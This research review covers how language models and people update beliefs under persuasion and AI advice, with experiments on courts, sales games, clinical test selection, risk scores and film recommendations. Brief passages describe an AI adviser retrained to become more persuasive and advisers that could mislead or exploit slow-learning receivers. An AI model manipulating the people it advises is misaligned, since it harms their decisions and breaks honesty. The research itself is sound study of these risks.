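Some language models respond to persuasion roughly as theory predicts. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in 62 settings with a clear theoretical answer. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models, matched the theory closely enough to be used in the paper's main experiments.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as the court in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A fixed program revealed the evidence in three rounds, beginning with the items that most favored either the prosecution or the defense. After the first round, GPT-5, instructed to use Bayes' rule, convicted 87% of defendants when the prosecution's best evidence came first and 22% when the defense's did. The model had seen different evidence in each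 case, so this gap isn't an error. By the third round it had seen the same evidence in both cases, so the order should no longer have mattered, but Cheng and colleagues report that it still did for every model they tested.

A court in this experiment has to weigh testimony it can already interpret, whereas learning what an adviser's signals mean takes many rounds. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount early in repeated games but by too little later. A receiver like this would be slow to notice if an adviser with a good record began to mislead it.

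*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in natural language, includes a repeated game similar to the shop's problem. A seller who knows each product's quality advises either one long-lived buyer, who sees the whole history, or a series of myopic buyers, who see summary statistics. For *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) entered programmed sellers in a GLEE competition. The sellers recommended every good product and a fixed share of the bad ones (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). Galat and Rizoiu assigned these shares at random in 7,391 games of 20 rounds, and fixed their main analysis before seeing the results. The buyers were a mixture of AI agents and people, so the results don't isolate how language models behave.

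In some games, good products were common or valuable enough that a Bayesian buyer would buy even from a seller who recommended everything. In those games, recommending everything instead of being honest raised sales from 61% of rounds to 81%, about half the predicted increase. In games where a Bayesian buyer would never buy from such a seller, sales fell by only 7 percentage points. Buyers responded in the direction theory predicts, but much too weakly. But they learned during the game. When sellers recommended everything, buyers bought in 78% of first rounds, and by the sixth round the rate had fallen to the 46% that honest sellers achieved.

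Wording could also matter, which the basic model rules out. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) lets a message's framing change the receiver's prior before any signal arrives. In Lin's example, a flattering description of an estate agent makes a buyer expect a better house, even though the description is the same whatever the house is like. In Galat and Rizoiu's games, however, replacing the standard message with a bare "Yes" or "No" made almost no difference to sales, and more persuasive language didn't clearly help.

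Neither the court experiment nor the competition measured swap regret, so they don't show whether an adviser could exploit these receivers as the investor's adviser did. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning models can learn to respond optimally without retraining, and tests them in five repeated games. Its theoretical result concerns the long run, so it is little help to a buyer with only 20 rounds.

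### Learning in a conversation and learning by retraining

A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the model can learn from the record only while the record is in its input. The next conversation starts without the record unless someone stores it.

Starting over in each conversation weakens the receiver's regret guarantee. With two signals and two actions, the standard regret bound over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{4T}$. Ignoring constants, this is 200 for a single record of 10,000 rounds. Splitting the same rounds into 500 separate conversations of 20 rounds gives a bound of about 9 per conversation and 4,500 in total, or nearly half a unit per round. An adviser could also repeat the same trick in every conversation.

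Retraining changes the weights, so its effects carry over to later conversations. Cheng and colleagues retrained three small models, rewarding them for beliefs close to those a given updating rule prescribed. The average error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.237 to 0.175 on rules with more extreme settings than those used in training. Retraining can also improve how a model learns from its input. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) trains a very small model to minimize swap regret directly, and proves that this builds a no-swap-regret learning rule into the model. Such a model could adapt to a new adviser without being retrained.

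But retraining can also help the adviser. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) kept the receiver's weights fixed and retrained the adviser, rewarding it for moving the receiver's opinion. The adviser became more persuasive, even to models it hadn't trained with.

If developers retrain an AI adviser, its record comes from an earlier version, so a receiver who judges by accumulated payoffs may keep trusting the new version because following the old one's advice led to high payoffs.

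## People who learn while an AI assists them

A receiver can trust an adviser completely and still use the information badly. A doctor who gets an accurate result from an unfamiliar blood test may read too much into it until she has seen what happened to several patients. In most of the models and experiments below, the receiver is a person, and the designer, which chooses what to show, is an AI or a platform that is usually the adviser too. Both sides want the same thing, except in the laboratory games near the end.

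### Choosing which tests a doctor sees

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study an algorithm that selects tests for a doctor. She uses the results to predict a patient's risk, which is

$$y = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i x_i.$$

The test results $x_i$ are independent and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the size of $a_i$ shows how much test $i$ matters. The algorithm knows these coefficients. The doctor believes that they are $h_i$, and in each round she sees at most $k$ results. She weights each one by $h_i$ and assumes that the hidden ones are average. If she knows $c$, her expected squared error is

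$$\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} a_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{shown}} (a_i-h_i)^2.$$

Showing a test therefore helps if $a_i^2$ is larger than $(a_i-h_i)^2$. For a positive coefficient, this means that she can overrate the test by up to a factor of two and still benefit from seeing it. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| Test | True coefficient | Doctor's belief | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
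|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |

The algorithm should show tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. Adding test 1, the most informative of the three, would raise the error to 0.2525, above the 0.14 she would get with no tests. Noti and colleagues call this the trade-off between informativeness and divergence. They suggest it also arises in weather apps, since many display humidity, which people know how to interpret, instead of the dew point, which is a better guide to discomfort.

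### Teaching her or working with what she knows

Suppose the doctor learns, so that each time she uses a test, her belief moves closer to the true coefficient. If a single use is enough to learn it exactly, showing all three tests leads to an error of 0.2525 in the first round and none afterwards. Showing only tests 2 and 3 leads to an error of 0.0925 in the first round and 0.09 in every later round, because she never learns about test 1. Over three or more rounds, her total error is lower if she sees all three.

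Noti and colleagues call this second trade-off "fixed vs. growth mindset". The algorithm can rely on what the person already understands, or accept worse predictions for a while so that she learns something more useful.

In the two-feature example, the algorithm can show only one feature per round. Feature 1 has a coefficient of 1, but the person believes it is −0.5, so she has the wrong sign. Feature 2 has a coefficient of 0.4, and she believes it is 0.75. If each use of a feature halves the gap between her belief and the truth, her errors are as follows.

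| Feature shown in every round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.41 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Feature 2 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The choice depends on the algorithm's discount factor $\delta$. Let $I = 1^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ be the difference in informativeness, $D = 1.5^2 - 0.35^2 \approx 2.13$ the difference in initial divergence, and $w$ the share of the gap that remains after each use. The algorithm should show feature 1 if $\delta$ is above

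$$\delta^* = \frac{D-I}{D-w^2I}.$$

For $w = 1/2$ the cutoff is 0.67, which corresponds to about three rounds on average if $\delta$ is the probability of another round. For a slow learner with $w = 0.9$, the cutoff is 0.89, or about nine rounds.

If the person's error on each feature shrinks toward zero with use, at a rate that depends only on how often she has used it, then some optimal policy shows the same features in every round. This is the main theorem, and it means the algorithm gains nothing by starting with a familiar feature and switching to a better one later. The person can't learn about a feature without seeing it, so waiting only postpones her early mistakes.

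In the example with $\delta = 0.8$, showing feature 1 from the start gives a total discounted error of 3.61, and waiting one round raises it to 4.01. With $\delta = 0.5$, showing feature 1 from the start gives 2.89, and waiting lowers the error to 2.57 after one round, 2.36 after two, and 2.14 if the algorithm never switches. If waiting one round lowers the error, waiting another round lowers it further, so the algorithm should never switch.

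This makes the best policy easy to compute. The algorithm works out the discounted value of each feature separately and shows the $k$ features with the highest positive values. The selection never becomes less informative when the algorithm is more patient or the learner is faster, and a patient enough algorithm always picks the most informative features.

The theorem depends on every round being alike. If some patients' cases were less serious than others, a hospital would want the doctor to learn the new test on those, and the best selection would then vary between rounds. The theorem also depends on the test results being independent. If two tests usually came back high together, a doctor who saw only one of them would attribute the effect of both to that one. Noti and colleagues leave correlated features to future work, along with people who respond strategically to the algorithm's choices.

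The algorithm also needs information about what the doctor believes and how fast she learns, but because it only picks the tests, mistakes in that information often increase her error only slightly. If it put her belief about test 3 at 0.25 when it was actually 0.15, it would leave the test out, and her error in a single round would rise only from 0.0925 to 0.10. In this model, the algorithm doesn't learn from her predictions.

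### What a person infers from the selection

The doctor in this model may misread a test result, but she never asks why the algorithm chose that test. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) focuses on this question. Its algorithm has access to a complete record, such as a job application, and picks a few features to highlight in each case. The reader knows how features are distributed and how they relate to each other. A sophisticated reader also takes into account the rule that selected the highlighted features, while a naive reader uses only the values she sees.

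Suppose a reader has to estimate how many of two tests are positive. Each test is equally likely to be positive or negative. The file contains the two results and four irrelevant entries, and the algorithm can show at most one item from it. The table gives the average squared error under three rules.

| Rule | Sophisticated reader | Naive reader |
|---|---|---|
| Always show test 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
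| Show test 1 if both results agree, otherwise nothing | 0 | 0.125 |
| Use the four irrelevant entries as a code for the results | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the middle rule, a sophisticated reader knows that both are positive if she sees a positive result, and that exactly one is if she sees nothing. The rule also helps a naive reader, who correctly guesses one when she sees nothing. The code works equally well for a sophisticated reader but is useless to a naive one.

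Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, while the best rule for naive readers can be found in polynomial time if the number of highlighted features is fixed. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers, even though this can leave sophisticated ones far from their best possible result.

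In a test on data for about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It even beat showing all 43 features other than the price. This is possible because the algorithm has the full record, including the price, and can leave out features that would mislead the reader. A hospital's algorithm wouldn't have the patient's outcome when choosing what to show, so it would probably gain less.

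In Guo and Spiess's model, readers are either naive or sophisticated from the start. But under the middle rule, a naive reader who saw outcomes over many rounds could notice that whenever the algorithm shows her test 1, test 2 has the same result. Her error would then fall from 0.125 to 0, as long as the designer didn't change the rule while she was learning it.

### When should an algorithm give advice?

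US judges often consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested whether people do better if an algorithm gives advice only in some cases. They recruited 1,096 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to five groups. Each participant estimated, for 50 real defendants, the risk of being arrested again or failing to appear in court. Participants made their own estimate first, and those who then saw the algorithm's estimate could revise theirs.

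| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | First estimate at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.5% |
| In random cases | 0.755 | 56.8% |
| Always | 0.770 | 58.0% |
| When a trained policy predicted that it would help | 0.781 | 62.5% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 | 60.6% |

The score is 1 minus the squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The trained policy had learned from 6,250 estimates by 250 people in an earlier experiment. It beat constant advice by only 0.011 on this score, but by 0.044 on one that uses unsquared errors. People with selective advice rated fewer harmless defendants as high-risk than people with constant advice did (23% compared with 38%), but they missed more of those who went on to violate their release terms (51% compared with 42%).

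Participants never found out what the defendants had done, so their only feedback was the algorithm's estimate. Their first estimates were closer to the algorithm's in every group that got advice, though they moved significantly closer over the 50 cases only in the last two groups. Measured against what defendants actually did, the improvement was weak. Noti and colleagues' model assumes that beliefs converge to the truth, but these participants seem to have learned more about the algorithm than about defendants.

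People given constant advice also picked up one of the algorithm's weaknesses, which was that it never gave a risk of zero. People without advice estimated zero risk in 10.5% of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. The share of first estimates at zero fell to 2.2% with constant advice and was 11.0% under the trained policy.

People followed advice more readily when it was rare. When the advice differed from their own estimate, they copied it exactly 73.5% of the time under the trained policy and 30.5% of the time under constant advice. The wording may explain part of this gap, because the trained policy's advice came with a warning that their estimate was likely to have a high error. But participants in the random group who happened to get less advice were also more likely to follow it (a correlation of −0.23).

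A defendant either violates the release terms or doesn't, so the higher of two estimates is more accurate only if the defendant violates them. Anyone in the last group who knew the selection rule could therefore have inferred the outcome from the advice, answering 100% whenever it was higher than their own estimate and 0% whenever it was lower. Instead, participants copied the suggested figure 72% of the time, like Guo and Spiess's naive reader. They saw no outcomes that could have helped them work out the rule.

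### Whether reliance changes with feedback

Using an AI many times may not teach people how far to rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares two experiments, one that gave participants feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant and one that didn't. With feedback, reliance on the assistants in the different conditions diverged over the early trials. Without it, reliance showed no systematic change. The researchers recruited 144 psychology undergraduates for the version without feedback. These participants' stated opinions of the assistants still varied somewhat with the condition. The more confident they were at first, the less likely the assistant was to change their answer.

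*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also gave participants no feedback and found no learning over time in the aggregate. Participants received a recommendation of "over 21" or "under 21" from an opaque algorithm. If they had known that it was right 80% of the time for both age groups, updating by Bayes' rule would have multiplied their odds on the recommended answer by four, moving someone from 50% to 80%. Instead, they tended to stick to their earlier belief. How far they moved depended on their confidence and on whether the recommendation matched that belief.

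To test Bayesian updating with feedback, researchers need to know how much a person expects to learn from a single answer. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyzes 7,200 trials with 240 people to separate inertia from learning. Before each of three tasks, participants said how accurate they thought the AI was and how accurate they would think it was after one correct or one incorrect answer. They then saw ten AI answers, chose each time whether to use the AI, found out whether it was right, and stated their belief again.

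Suppose someone starts out 70% confident that the AI's next answer will be right, and says that one correct answer would raise this to 73%. Her starting belief then carries the weight of nine past answers. If the AI gets five of ten answers wrong, her confidence should fall to about 59%. If it is still 70%, she hasn't updated as much as her own estimate implies she should.

Participants found out whether the AI was right even when they chose not to use it, so there was no selective labels problem. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the researchers fix the AI's accuracy for each block of trials and place its errors at random. This makes belief updating easy to measure, but it also prevents the AI from changing in response to what people do.

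### How film recommendations change beliefs and choices

A recommendation can remind people that a film exists or tell them something about it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two effects on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three groups of similar predicted quality. For about six months, the site recommended films from only the first group. It also asked users what ratings they expected to give films in the first and second groups. It neither recommended films from the third group nor asked about them.

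On their stricter measure of viewing, users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group, 1.4% of those the site only asked about, and 3.2% of those in the recommended group. These figures cover sets of matched films in which the site asked about or recommended at least one. Asking about a film reminds people of it, as recommending it does, so Aridor and colleagues conclude that the information in a recommendation matters more than the reminder. But a place among the "top picks" on the home page may also be a stronger reminder than a survey question.

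The evidence on beliefs is weaker. Users were more likely to watch a film the more they expected to like it and the more certain they were. The probability of watching was about 1 percentage point higher for each extra star of expected rating, and about 3 points higher when users were most certain than when they were least certain. On average, however, a recommendation had no detectable effect on expected ratings or certainty. It changed beliefs only when users were uncertain to begin with, as Bayes' rule predicts. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that a recommendation lowered stated uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the expected rating 0.055 stars closer to the site's prediction.

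Changes that small would explain about 0.1 percentage points of extra viewing, while recommendations added about 1.8 points beyond the effect of asking. Part of the gap arises because Aridor and colleagues could measure later beliefs only for films that users still hadn't watched, which leaves out the users whom a recommendation had persuaded most. Recommendations also led users to visit the details pages of more films, raising the share visited by 4.5 percentage points from 1.2%, and beliefs changed more when users had read the page. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) again finds that information has the stronger influence, and that beliefs drive choices particularly among less experienced consumers.

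Users' own learning can create a feedback loop. After watching a film, users were more certain about similar films and so more likely to choose them later. Recommendations alone had no such effect. The site's part in the loop was limited because the groups stayed fixed, and users' viewing could not add a film to the recommended group.

Most platforms don't collect users' beliefs about items they haven't tried. Ratings can't show whether users skipped a film because they expected to dislike it or because they had never considered it. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a survey procedure that other platforms could adopt to help them distinguish these cases.

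### Persuasion in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2018), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the basic persuasion model with people as both senders and receivers. In the set-up that Frechette (2017) presents, an urn holds two blue balls and one red one. The receiver wins $2 for correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from the urn, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver says "red". This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of one third, so a fully committed sender can get the receiver to say "red" two thirds of the time.

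Without commitment, theory predicts that messages carry no information if senders can lie. If senders can only tell the truth or stay silent, one with a red ball will reveal it, so the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue and always learns the color. Commitment should therefore make messages more informative when senders can lie and less informative when they can't. Both senders and receivers responded to commitment, and the results moved in the predicted direction, but they didn't match the exact predictions, and behavior varied considerably across senders.

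Experiments in which one side gains information over time are harder to find. *An Experimental Study of Dynamic Disclosure Games* (2026) is a registered plan to compare static and dynamic games in which an informed sender can disclose verifiable evidence. In Galat and Rizoiu's sales games, buyers learned over 20 rounds, but some of the buyers were AI agents.

### If developers retrained the AI on these people

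None of these experiments measured what happens when developers retrain an AI on the choices of the people it assists. Noti and Chen's trained policy came closest to adapting. It took each participant's first estimate into account and gave less advice as those estimates improved relative to the algorithm's, but the policy did not change during the experiment.

The AI had learned when to withhold advice using data from people who had never seen the algorithm's estimates. If developers retrained it on data from people who always got advice, that data would contain only about a fifth as many zero-risk estimates, because those people had mostly stopped making them. To keep collecting independent judgments, developers would have to leave some people without advice, and in this experiment those people scored 0.719 instead of 0.781.
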